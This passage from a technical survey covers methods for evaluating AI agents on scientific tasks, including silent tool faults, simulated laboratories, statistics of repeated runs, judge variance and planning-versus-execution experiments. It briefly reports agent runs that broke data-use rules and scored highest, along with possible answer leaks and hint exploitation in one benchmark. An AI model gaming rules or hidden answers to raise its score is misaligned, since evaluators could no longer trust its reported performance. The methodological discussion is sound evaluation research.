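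Adding a stronger supervising model and automatic checks cut fabrications from 17.3% to 10.8%. One check recalculated totals from the rows the agent had retrieved. That would catch an arithmetic mistake but not the missing half of the sales table, because the agent had correctly added up the rows it had. An independent row count would have revealed the missing rows.

Silent faults of this kind also occur in real scientific tools. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 biological resources that agents can reach through the ToolUniverse platform. It reports 91 confirmed cases in which a call seemed to work but returned an incomplete or misleading result without adequate warning. The fault lay in the resource's programming interface in 52 cases and in the software connecting that interface to the agent in 25. One search, for example, could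 not distinguish a molecule from its chemically modified form. Because the researchers first searched the documentation for likely problems, the count does not measure how often ordinary requests fail. Still, the cases show that a benchmark with only timeouts and error messages leaves out a realistic danger.

### Could the agent have known?

Before saying that an agent ignored contrary evidence, a tester has to show that the agent had the evidence when it used the bad result. Suppose a tool reports that it has added salt to a protein simulation but leaves the file unchanged. An agent that reads the file and still reports a salted system has ignored evidence. An agent that reports a salted system before reading the file, or without ever reading it, has failed to check, provided it had a way to do so.

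In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction on retail and airline tasks. For every fault, they specified which observations would contradict the false information and confirmed that an agent could obtain them before using that information. They then recorded when the contradicting evidence appeared and when the agent first used the affected fact. In 44 of the 1,191 runs with faults, the agent relied on the false information and contradicting evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the first use in only 17 of those 44 runs, so a tester who counted them all as cases of ignored evidence would be wrong about 27.

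In the earlier results, a high rate of wrong answers after silent faults shows that bad data spread into agents' conclusions. It does not show that agents disregarded warnings, unless the records show that a warning had arrived. In the salt example, a developer should confirm that the agent can inspect the file and should record when it does. If the agent could not have observed anything that revealed the fault, the task measures how vulnerable the whole system is and provides little evidence about the agent's judgement.

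### An agent that plays the laboratory

Replays and injected faults cover a limited set of requests, but a scientist can propose experiments that nobody anticipated. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) uses a second agent to play the laboratory. Each of its 52 tasks comes from real research records, such as an open notebook or a paper with its data. The tested agent receives what the laboratory knew at a certain point, describes the experiments it wants in ordinary language and pays for them from a budget. It then writes a report, and a model judge compares the report with the findings recorded later.

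The laboratory agent first looks for the requested experiment in the records. If it isn't there, the agent runs a *calculator*, a program fitted to that laboratory's data that can estimate results for nearby settings. Results for separate samples include random variation at the level the laboratory measured, so the tested agent can learn something by repeating an experiment. When neither the records nor the literature supports an answer, the laboratory agent marks the request as a simulation limit and charges nothing.

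Claude Fable 5.2 had the best average score, 45.0 out of 100, while a route that experts took from the records scored 97.8. A typical failure shows why such a test should include faulty measurements. A sugar assay on oysters gave readings about 30% too low. Claude Opus 5.5 tested the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause, but never tested the one-microlitre transfer, which delivered only about 70% of the sample.

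Wan and Zhu tested how closely the simulated laboratories match real ones by repeating requests that the real laboratories had made. A language model given only the task description departed from the record 41% of the time, compared with 14% when it had the raw records and 2% for the laboratory agent. New experiments are harder to simulate because their results are not in the record. To test this case, the researchers hid some measurements for three tasks and rebuilt the calculators without them. The median error was 0.74% for settings between known ones and 2.47% for settings beyond them.

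That is good evidence for experiments close to the records, but three tasks can't represent all 52. In successful runs, more than a third of the requests were for experiments outside the expert route. In six tasks, the researchers also replaced the calculators' assumptions with equally plausible ones. This changed 12% to 44% of the calculators' outputs, but most of the tested agents' conclusions stayed the same.

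The laboratory agent has access to the hidden answer because its results must agree with that answer, so it could leak it. An audit of 7,808 replies found one leak that the judge had missed, in a run that scored zero anyway. A subtler risk is that the tested agent can infer from a free "simulation limit" reply that an experiment is probably not part of the solution, which is a hint no real laboratory would give.

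### Budgeted campaigns on published measurements

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) gives agents less freedom but mostly real measurements. Each of its six campaigns offers a fixed list of experiments in biology, chemistry or materials science. The agent selects a batch, receives the results and uses them to choose the next batch. In five campaigns the results are published measurements, and in the sixth they come from a model of catalyst performance.

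In one campaign, the agent looks for good conditions for a reaction that joins two molecules. In each of four rounds, it can order 48 measurements from 2,764 options. To pass the *discovery gate*, it must find at least 32 of the 168 best options, whereas random choice would find about 12. To pass the *learning gate*, it must submit a program that ranks other options, which it could not measure, and puts many of the best near the top.

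Ten combinations of model and harness made 180 attempts, and 51 passed both gates. GPT-6 Astra passed 72% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67%. Of the 129 failures, 29 missed only the discovery gate, 34 missed only the learning gate and 66 missed both. An agent can therefore find good experiments without learning what makes them good, or learn this too late to use it.

The five replayed campaigns use results from real experiments, but they don't fully reproduce how a laboratory works because an agent can order each option only once. It never has to decide whether to repeat a measurement after a surprisingly good result, and it can't add a control experiment that isn't among the options. Wen and Liu required the published data to include repeated measurements, which makes it less likely that an option counts as good through luck, but the agent still gets no practice in judging noise.

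The catalyst campaign has a different weakness, which is that an agent could pass by finding alloys that the model overrates. The campaign covers all 980 alloys of a certain kind, more than the original study had shortlisted, so it relies on the model for the rest. Wen and Liu acknowledge that the model is only as reliable as the data behind it, and they plan to connect the same software to a physical laboratory. Making and measuring the alloys that agents choose would show how many of their apparent successes are real.

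## How many runs are needed, and how should reliability be reported?

An agent can pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday even if the tester has frozen every tool and database, because the model chooses its words partly at random. A benchmark score therefore depends on luck as well as ability. The luck has four sources, and a tester can measure each one by varying it while holding the others fixed:

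| Source | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | The set happens to contain many easy acids | Compare average success across tasks |
| The agent | It copies a string correctly in one run and wrongly in the next | Repeat the task with the same tool settings |
| The tools | A simulation starts from a different random number | Repeat the same calls with new seeds |
| The judge | A model passes a report once and fails it the next time | Grade the same record again |

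If the tester runs each task only once, these sources are mixed together. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a tester can't measure a test's noise from single runs.

### Repeated runs are not new tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks five times each and passes 60 of the 100 runs. Treating the runs as 100 independent results gives a success rate of 60%, plus or minus 10 percentage points. But if the agent passed twelve tasks every time and failed the other eight every time, the repeats added no information about how it would do on a new task, and the tester has only 20 independent observations.

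To allow for this, the tester averages the runs of each task and computes the interval from those averages:

mean ± t × s / √n

Here n is the number of tasks, s is the standard deviation of the task averages, and t is the same kind of factor as in the prediction interval (2.09 for 20 tasks). If twelve tasks average 1 and eight average 0, s is 0.50 and the interval is 60% plus or minus 24 percentage points. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark with three runs per task, uses this method.

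The *cluster bootstrap* serves the same purpose but uses simulation. A program draws tasks at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each task it draws, and recalculates the score thousands of times. The middle 95% of those scores form the interval. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used it for 15 tasks with five runs each, and notes that intervals based on single attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower.

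Treating the best agent's 63 runs on scBench-Long as independent gives the published interval of 16% to 37%. Using the 21 tasks as the unit of analysis instead widens it to about 9% to 42%.

These intervals describe how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind. A developer who only wants to know whether the score would be similar if the same tasks were run again needs to count only the variation between runs of each task. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of interval using 16 models and 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. Pooling all the runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and twice as wide as they should be for the same ones. With suitable intervals for new problems, the data were not enough to tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked next to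 each other. The models answered in a single turn without tools, so the numbers may differ for agents.

A tester comparing two agents should give both the same tasks and analyze the difference in score on each task, because a hard task lowers both scores. Small differences can still be noise. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports rerunning an unchanged agent on the same customer-service tasks three days later. The success rate was the same, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −7 to +7 points.

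Very low success rates make ranking even harder. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 106 long office tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.7 completed four (3.8%) and GPT-5.5 completed two (1.9%). If no task was completed by both, two equally good agents would split six successes at least that unevenly 69% of the time.

### pass@k and pass^k

An average success rate of 60% can describe very different agents. Two other measures distinguish them. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. For a task that the agent passes with probability p:

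pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

| Agent | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 60% of the time on every task | 60% | 94% | 22% |
| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks and never on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Retrying could help the first agent a great deal, but only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is hard when nothing flags a mistake, as with the extra carbon in the three-acid task. Taking the majority answer would raise success only from 60% to 65% if the wrong runs agree. Retrying doesn't help the second agent, but a laboratory that knows which tasks that agent can do could rely on a single run for each.

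A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If the agent succeeds in c of m runs, the estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose an agent passes four of five runs. There are ten ways to choose three of the five, and four of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, which is too high on average. Cubing the benchmark's overall average is also wrong, since it would give the second agent 22% instead of 60%.

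*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports all three measures for software agents. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of problems on average, 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. If the problems had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only 0.5% of them in all five runs.

### How far a score moves between runs

The same study measured how much the score itself changes between repeats. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each in two harnesses and at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words). Each combination attempted the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 runs in all. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

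Setting the temperature to zero should make a model choose the most likely token every time, but the scores still varied, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then diverged by a few words. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

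To find out how many times an agent must go through the benchmark, a tester can use

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs and Δ is the true difference between two agents. The constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With the median σ of 1.5 points, each agent needs about 9 runs per task to detect a 2-point gain and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Nine runs of 500 tasks are 4,500 attempts per agent.

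A science benchmark with 20 to 50 tasks has fewer results to average. If single tasks vary as much as they did in the software study, σ grows to 4.7 points with 50 tasks and 7.5 points with 20. The formula then gives these numbers of runs per task for each agent:

| True difference | 500 tasks | 50 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9 | 89 | 221 |
| 5 points | 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 10 points | 1 | 4 | 9 |
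| 20 points | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With three runs per task, which is common, a tester can expect to detect a gap of about 11 points on 50 tasks or 17 points on 20. These figures cover only the gap on those particular tasks. The next table adds the uncertainty about new tasks, for an agent averaging 60%. It is based on assumed variances of 0.11 between runs of the same task, as in the software study, and 0.13 between tasks.

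| Tasks | Runs per task | 95% interval, same tasks | 95% interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | ±15 points | ±21 points |
| 20 | 3 | ±8 | ±18 |
| 20 | 10 | ±5 | ±16 |
| 50 | 1 | ±9 | ±14 |
| 50 | 3 | ±5 | ±11 |
| 50 | 10 | ±3 | ±10 |

Even unlimited runs would leave the last column at about ±16 points for 20 tasks and ±10 for 50.

### Fifty-two runs of one task

A laboratory that wants to automate one analysis cares about how much results vary between runs of that task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured this variation for a data-analysis job. The agent receives working code that predicts flight delays and can run up to 40 experiments to improve it. The score is the AUC on a million flights that the agent never sees. Each of three harnesses was tested with two models, with 52 runs per pairing.

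The averages of the six pairings spanned 0.0095, but the runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. If a tester compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that it would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each harness to confirm differences of the size they saw.

Three attempts were enough to improve the result, though. Keeping the best one, chosen using data the agent was allowed to use, raised the median AUC by 0.0081, almost as much as the gap between the best and worst pairings. This required rejecting runs that broke the rules on data use. Only 10 of the 312 runs did, but those 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs. The study can't show which pairing is better at data analysis in general, because 52 runs of one task don't show how a pairing would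 do on other tasks.

### What the intraclass correlation measures

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = b / (b + w)

Here b is the variance between tasks and w is the variance between runs of the same task. The ICC is 1 if each task gives the same result on every run but results differ between tasks, and 0 if the agent has the same chance of success on every task. The two agents with 60% success therefore have ICCs of 0 and 1.

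In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two older models 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of general assistants that use tools. On the hardest of the three levels, they obtained these results:

| Model, with web search | Accuracy | ICC | Variance between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.160 |

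GPT-5 appears less consistent than GPT-4o in Mustahsan and colleagues' own data, although they conclude that it was more consistent as well as more accurate. Solving the formula for w gives 0.044 for GPT-4o and 0.094 for GPT-5, so two runs of the same question would disagree about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o had a low ICC because it failed almost every question, which left little difference between questions.

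The ICC is useful for planning, since a high value means that rerunning the same tasks will add little information about new ones. To describe how dependable an agent is, a tester should report pass^k or the share of tasks on which runs disagree. The ICC also takes many runs to estimate. The estimate settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on the two easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

### Variation from the judge

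When a model grades the work, some of the variation between runs comes from the grading. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 258 tasks in which agents read images and call tools for a simulated user. Across three repeats of the whole test with GPT-5.4, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. Grading one fixed set of GPT-5.4's records three times gave a standard deviation of 0.95 points.

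Each full repeat was graded afresh, so the 1.21 points include variation from the judge as well as from the agent and the simulated user. Subtracting the judge's variance leaves about 0.75 points for the agent and the simulated user together. For Kimi K2.6, the judge's figure (0.79) was higher than the figure for full repeats (0.70). This can't be true of the underlying values, because full repeats include the judge's variation. Three repeats are too few to separate these sources of variation precisely.

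Changing the judge had a much larger effect. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 48.8% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as judge, 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5% with Qwen 3.5. The order of the agents hardly changed, but agents from the Qwen family scored 6.8 points higher with Qwen as judge than with Gemini, while the others scored 1.3 points higher. Repeating the grading with one judge or adding tasks can't reveal a bias like this. On one chat benchmark in *CyclicJudge* (2026), consistent differences between judges made up more than 94% of the variance in a model's score.

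Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's shows whether the judge is stricter or more lenient than they are. In a sample of 100 runs, Ma and colleagues' default judge passed 34, while the majority vote of three experts passed 44. Reporting only the judge's repeatability would not reveal this ten-point difference.

### Reliability beyond repeated success

A laboratory may also want to know whether an agent copes with a reworded request or can tell when it has probably failed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and define twelve measures for them:

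| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs |
| Robustness | Whether success holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is |

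One measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04, while one that always passes 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent that fails everything also scores 1, so the success rate should be reported alongside this measure. The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.20 instead of 0, because its observed success rate on each task would differ from 50%.

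Predictability has two parts, *calibration* and *discrimination*. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which runs to check. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence on successful runs than on failed ones. The *Brier score* combines the two by averaging the squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

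Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on GAIA and on 26 customer-service tasks, with five runs per task. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, and barely at all on GAIA. Outcomes remained inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled injected tool faults well, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA.

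Neither benchmark is scientific, and each used a single harness, so the findings may not carry over to laboratory work. Some of the measures also suit science better than others. Similar steps in every run make an analysis easier to audit, but an agent that reaches the same binding energy by two sound methods gives stronger evidence than one that repeats a single method. Discrimination is probably the most useful measure to add to a science benchmark. It only requires the agent to state its confidence at the end of each run, and it shows whether a laboratory could limit its checks to low-confidence results.

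### Harness, budget and cost

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the harness affects rankings, using about 31,000 runs from 22 benchmarks, including the scientific benchmarks CORE-Bench, SciCode and ScienceAgentBench. It estimated how well each ranking would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, with the harness fixed, scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the models alone scored 0.15 to 0.84, because some models gain more than others from a given harness.

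For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the reliability is

M / (M + MT / n + MH / h + E / (n × h))

where M is the variance from lasting differences between models, MT the variance from models suiting different tasks, MH the variance from models suiting different harnesses, and E everything else. The test has n tasks and h harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks MT and E but leaves MH untouched. Suppose M is 1 and MH is 0.5. With one harness, the reliability can't exceed 0.67 however many tasks the benchmark has, but with three harnesses it could reach 0.86.

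In the real data, adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. The estimates are rough because most of the individual benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses. A laboratory choosing a complete system can still use a test with one harness if it will run the system with that harness, but a developer who wants to claim that one model is better than another needs results from several harnesses.

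The choice of harness can affect cost more than it affects the result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that, at list prices, the same job with the same model cost $0.08 per run in a harness called pi and $1.86 in Claude Code. Most of the difference came from how much of the input the provider could reuse from earlier requests and bill at a lower rate.

Accounting for token use can also reverse a comparison. In Ma and colleagues' tests, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 29.1% to 41.5% but doubled its token use from 159,000 to 317,000 per task. Dividing token use by the success rate gives about 546,000 tokens per success without reasoning and 764,000 with it. Running without reasoning is therefore better if someone can quickly recognise failures and try again. If checking an answer takes a chemist half a day, the higher success rate matters far more than the extra tokens.

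Each score should come with the versions of the model and harness, the reasoning setting, the limits on steps, time and money, and the average cost per run. The average must include failed runs, since successful runs used 7% to 40% fewer tokens than failed ones in Ma and colleagues' tests. For scientific tasks, the cost should also include computing time and materials, which can cost much more than using the model.

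### More tasks or more runs?

When tasks are already available and each run is expensive, it is better to spend the budget on more tasks. With the variances assumed above, 60 runs give these intervals for success on new tasks:

| Tasks | Runs per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | ±12 points |
| 20 | 3 | ±18 |
| 6 | 10 | ±30 |

But someone has to write and check each new task. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs per task that yields the most precision for the money:

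R = √(w × cost of a task / (b × cost of a run))

Suppose a task costs $2,000 to build and a run costs $20. With w = 0.11 and b = 0.13, the best number is about nine runs per task. If each run needs $500 of simulation, the best number falls to about two. It also falls when the benchmark tests many agents, because each task is built only once but every agent needs its own runs. With ten agents at $20 per run, the best number is about three runs per agent on each task.

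Besides improving precision, repeated runs are needed to measure how consistent an agent is, and pass^3 requires at least three runs per task. For a benchmark with 50 tasks, three runs of each is a reasonable minimum if the budget allows 150 runs per agent. If it doesn't, the tester can run every task once and repeat a random sample, chosen before seeing any results.

Some experiments are too expensive to repeat. If an agent passes 7 of 12 laboratory tasks with one run each, its observed success rate is 58%, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 85%. The developer should publish the count and the interval, and should not rank that agent above one that passed 6 of the 12.

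## How can experiments separate planning failures from execution failures?

Repeated runs show how often an agent fails, but to improve the agent, a developer also needs to know whether the failures came from planning or execution. In a *planning failure*, the agent chose steps that would not have solved the task even if it had carried them all out correctly. In an *execution failure*, the chosen steps would have solved the task, but the agent carried one out wrongly or dropped it.

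The extra carbon in chloroacetic acid is an execution failure because the agent planned the right twelve calls but miscopied a string. Another agent might copy every string correctly but plan to name the acid with the highest free energy. That is a planning failure, because the agent would name acetic acid, the weakest of the three, however well it ran the calculations. An endpoint check would mark both answers wrong without distinguishing the two kinds of failure.

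### Borderline cases

Some failures are harder to classify. Suppose an agent makes a sound plan to optimise all three acids with the same quick method, but the optimisation of formic acid stops before it converges. The agent follows its plan anyway and computes a free energy from the unfinished geometry. A tester could call this a planning failure, because the agent should have changed the plan, but it is more useful to record it separately as a failure to replan, because neither a better first plan nor more careful copying would have prevented it.

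The classification also depends on how detailed the plan is. Suppose an agent calculates the free energy of each acid with a method that ignores the water. This would be an execution failure if the plan said only to "compute the free energy of each acid", but a planning failure if the plan had named the method. Testers therefore need to set the level of detail for plans before they compare agents.

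A planning mistake can look like an execution mistake in a run's log. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans that a program can carry out, distinguishes *immediate* failures, which block a step, from *latent* failures, which give no signal when they happen. In the acid task, a plan that leaves out the geometry-building step would cause an error at the optimisation step, and a reader of the log might blame the optimisation call. The plan to pick the highest free energy would never cause an error.

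When one model plans and another acts, a run can also fail because the two are poorly coordinated. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), a planner set sub-goals in grid puzzles and an actor pursued them. A language model then classified the failed runs. By its classification, the planner and the actor had incompatible views of the puzzle's state in 85.0% of these runs, and the actor strayed from its sub-goal in 31.1%, with some runs showing both problems. Only 8.4% were attributed to weak planning or execution alone. A model's classification of run records is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only one part of the system.

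### Four conditions

The most informative experiment of this kind has four conditions. The agent works either from its own plan or from a supplied plan that experts have shown to work, and either the agent or a reliable executor carries the plan out. These success rates are invented:

| | Agent carries out the plan | Reliable executor carries out the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own plan | 30% | 45% |
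| Supplied plan | 60% | 100% |

For the acids, the supplied plan would list the twelve calls and the rule for ranking the results. The reliable executor could be a short program that makes each call as the plan specifies, without miscopying strings. Sinha and colleagues gave their models the plan and all the information, so they tested only the lower-left condition. The horizon residual doesn't separate planning from execution either, because a prepared start corrects the agent's files and may also reveal which step comes next.

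An experiment can isolate planning failures only if the executor does not improve the plan. *OrchBench* (2026) uses a deterministic simulator to carry out plans that divide work among several agents, and lowers the score when a plan fails to pass on information that a later agent needs. These omissions account for much of the difference between strong and weak planners, so an executor that filled them in would hide the differences in planning ability that the test is supposed to measure.

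Testers often can't remove an agent's plan. *CLIMATEAGENT* (2025), a system for analysing climate data, assigns work to its components from a list of subtasks and can't run without that list. In such a system, testers can only replace the plan with a better or worse one.

### Why the order of repair matters

The agent in the table fails 70% of the time on its own. If the developer fixes planning first, the supplied plan raises success from 30% to 60% and the reliable executor adds the other 40 points, so planning accounts for 30 of the 70 points, or 43%. If the developer fixes execution first, the executor adds only 15 points and the supplied plan adds the other 55, so planning accounts for 79% of the same failures.

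The two shares differ because some tasks have both faults. If the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, and any task that one repair fixes alone is not fixed by the other alone, then out of 100 tasks the agent solves 30 unaided, needs only a better plan on 30, needs only better execution on 15, and needs both on 25. Those 25 tasks succeed only after the second repair, so whichever repair is made second gets all the credit for them.

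The four counts are better to report than a share, because they don't depend on the order of the repairs. To get them, the tester has to compare the conditions task by task, since the averages don't show how many tasks either repair alone would fix. The count of tasks with both faults is also imprecise. With 100 independent runs in each condition, an estimate of 25 would have a 95% interval of about 9 to 41.

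A developer who needs a single share for each part can use the *Shapley value*, which averages the part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be repaired. Here planning's value is (30 + 55)/2 = 42.5 points (61%) and execution's is 27.5 points (39%). *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) calculates Shapley values for an agent's planning, reasoning and action modules. On algebra problems, the values correlated fairly well with another model's ratings of the modules' work (0.81 for planning and 0.67 for action).

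Adding a planning component to an agent measures the effect of the plans it writes, which may differ from the effect of a good plan. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components with a small model. On questions that require several facts, adding tool use raised accuracy by an average of 17.7 percentage points, while adding planning lowered it by 2.9 points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.5). One possible reason is that the small model wrote poor plans. Supplying it with good plans would have tested that explanation.

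### One executor for every planner

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compares planners by giving them all the same executor, the coding agent Claude Opus 4.8. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data for a language model. The tested model describes an experiment in words, and a monitoring model checks that the description leaves no research decisions to the coding agent. The coding agent then writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the result, and the tested model designs the next experiment. Each run has a budget of 40 hours of computing.

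Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent and the same budget as the models. A model's score compares its computing time with that of the best expert on each task. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model needed 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Better coding can't explain this lead, because the experts used the same coding agent. However, a Claude model may describe experiments in a way that is easy for another Claude model to follow.

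The records also showed a weakness in the models' planning. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied between repeats, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Dividing the work could have lowered the models' scores, since the planner never sees the code. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs in a single session. It scored 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it planned for a separate coder. This is the right check for faults in the handoff, but the result was imprecise. The 95% interval for the effect of the split runs from a 31% decrease in score to a 67% increase.

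The tasks also made planning easier than it is in most laboratories, because the models could see a score after every experiment. When the researchers withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop could be due to chance with so few tasks. The benchmark varies the planner but uses only one executor. To measure execution, a tester could give the experts' written experiments to several coding agents and compare their results.

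### Supplying clean measurements

In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) left the agent in charge but replaced the data from an earlier stage. Their benchmark, Q-DevBench, has 37 tasks based on real experiments in condensed-matter physics. The agent operates simulated instruments, most of which return values interpolated from recorded measurements. It must then work out a result from the data, such as the temperature of a superconducting transition.

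Ten combinations of model and harness met 70% to 83% of the grading criteria for measurement, but only 28% to 46% of those for analysis. Nine then did the analysis alone, using clean reference data. The share of analysis criteria they met rose by 26 percentage points on average, which closed about two-thirds of the gap between measurement and analysis. Claude Opus 4.6's share rose from 46% to 79%.

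The comparison changed several things at once, so it doesn't establish that bad measurements caused most of the analysis failures. Agents that received the data didn't have to decide what to measure, which is planning, or operate the instruments, which is execution. They also had much less text to keep track of. The grading differed too, because the analysis-only runs skipped a stage in which a language model reviews the agent's code.

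Two more conditions would separate the effect of the data from the effect of the long session. In the first, the agent would analyse its own measurements in a new session. In the second, it would complete the whole measurement session and then analyse the clean data. If the agent did well in the first condition, the long session would be the more likely cause of the failure. If it did badly in the first and well in the second, the more likely cause would be its measurements.

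The experiment shows why a list of errors can mislead a developer. A classification of the grading reports attributed 36% of the missing criteria to mistakes in quantitative analysis and only 1.5% to operating the instruments. But every combination analysed clean data better, so the analysis errors were not simply due to a lack of analytical skill.

### Supplying a published protocol

A study in quantum chemistry came closer to supplying a whole plan. Lee and Rondinelli (2026), in *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, had Claude Opus 5 calculate the energies at which electrons in 84 molecules move to higher states. The hardest decision is which electrons and orbitals the program should treat in full detail. After a poor choice, the calculation can converge without an error and still describe the wrong state. The agent worked with three levels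 of information, and the researchers compared its results with 558 reference energies:

| Information supplied | Reference energies matched | Average error (eV) | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software manual and a database of earlier studies | 24.9% | 0.373 | 131 |
| The same, with a guide to diagnosing and fixing failures | 44.1% | 0.339 | 576 |
| Everything needed to reproduce the reference calculations | 67.7% | 0.023 | 2,459 |

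At the third level, the agent no longer had to make the main planning decisions, but it still missed 180 of the 558 energies. For 117 of them it used up its eight attempts without success, and for 51 it reached a wrong solution. With more attempts, it might have found some of the 117.

One of the agent's mistakes is a clear execution failure. Its program and the program behind the reference values weight electronic states differently when averaging over them. The agent's instructions explained this, but it still did not match the reference weights for 56 states, where the average error was 0.045 eV. It corrected the weights for 22 states, where the average error was 0.008 eV.

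The rise from 24.9% to 67.7% does not isolate the effect of planning, because the agent ran almost 19 times as many calculations at the third level as at the first. It also had the publications behind the reference values, so it may have known the target energies and been able to tell when a calculation had gone wrong. The average error is small partly because the reference values came from the protocol the agent was following. A stricter experiment would remove the published energies from the supplied material and allow the same number of calculations at every level.

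### First errors and looking ahead

Researchers can also study planning in a setting where execution can't fail. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts. Every move worked as intended and the network always contained a route to the answer, so an agent could fail only by choosing a bad move or stopping at the wrong point.

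They compared four ways of choosing moves. The simplest takes whichever next move looks best. *Beam search* keeps several partial routes open, and *lookahead* simulates a few moves before choosing. FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates many routes, uses the outcomes to reassess the first move, and plans again after each move. A *trap* is a move that looks best at first but leads to a poor result.

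| Method | Average step of the first error | Fell into a trap on the first move | Recovered after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next move | 1.6 | 56% | 5% |
| Beam search | 2.0 | 72% | 11% |
| Lookahead | 2.8 | 24% | 22% |
| FLARE | 3.2 | 18% | 30% |

When an agent makes an early error and then fails, the error didn't necessarily cause the failure, because a hard question could produce both. Wang and colleagues therefore forced the first move. The methods they compared did about equally well after a correct first move, and all failed after a trap, so the first choice largely decided the outcome in this setting. The models were small or old, and current models may do some looking ahead in their written reasoning.

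A laboratory agent with a single small sample faces the same kind of problem. The test that gives the most information immediately may destroy the sample, leaving none for a second test. Looking ahead would help only if the agent could roughly predict what each test would show. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this ability by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between guessing that the score would not change and the best prediction that random variation allows.

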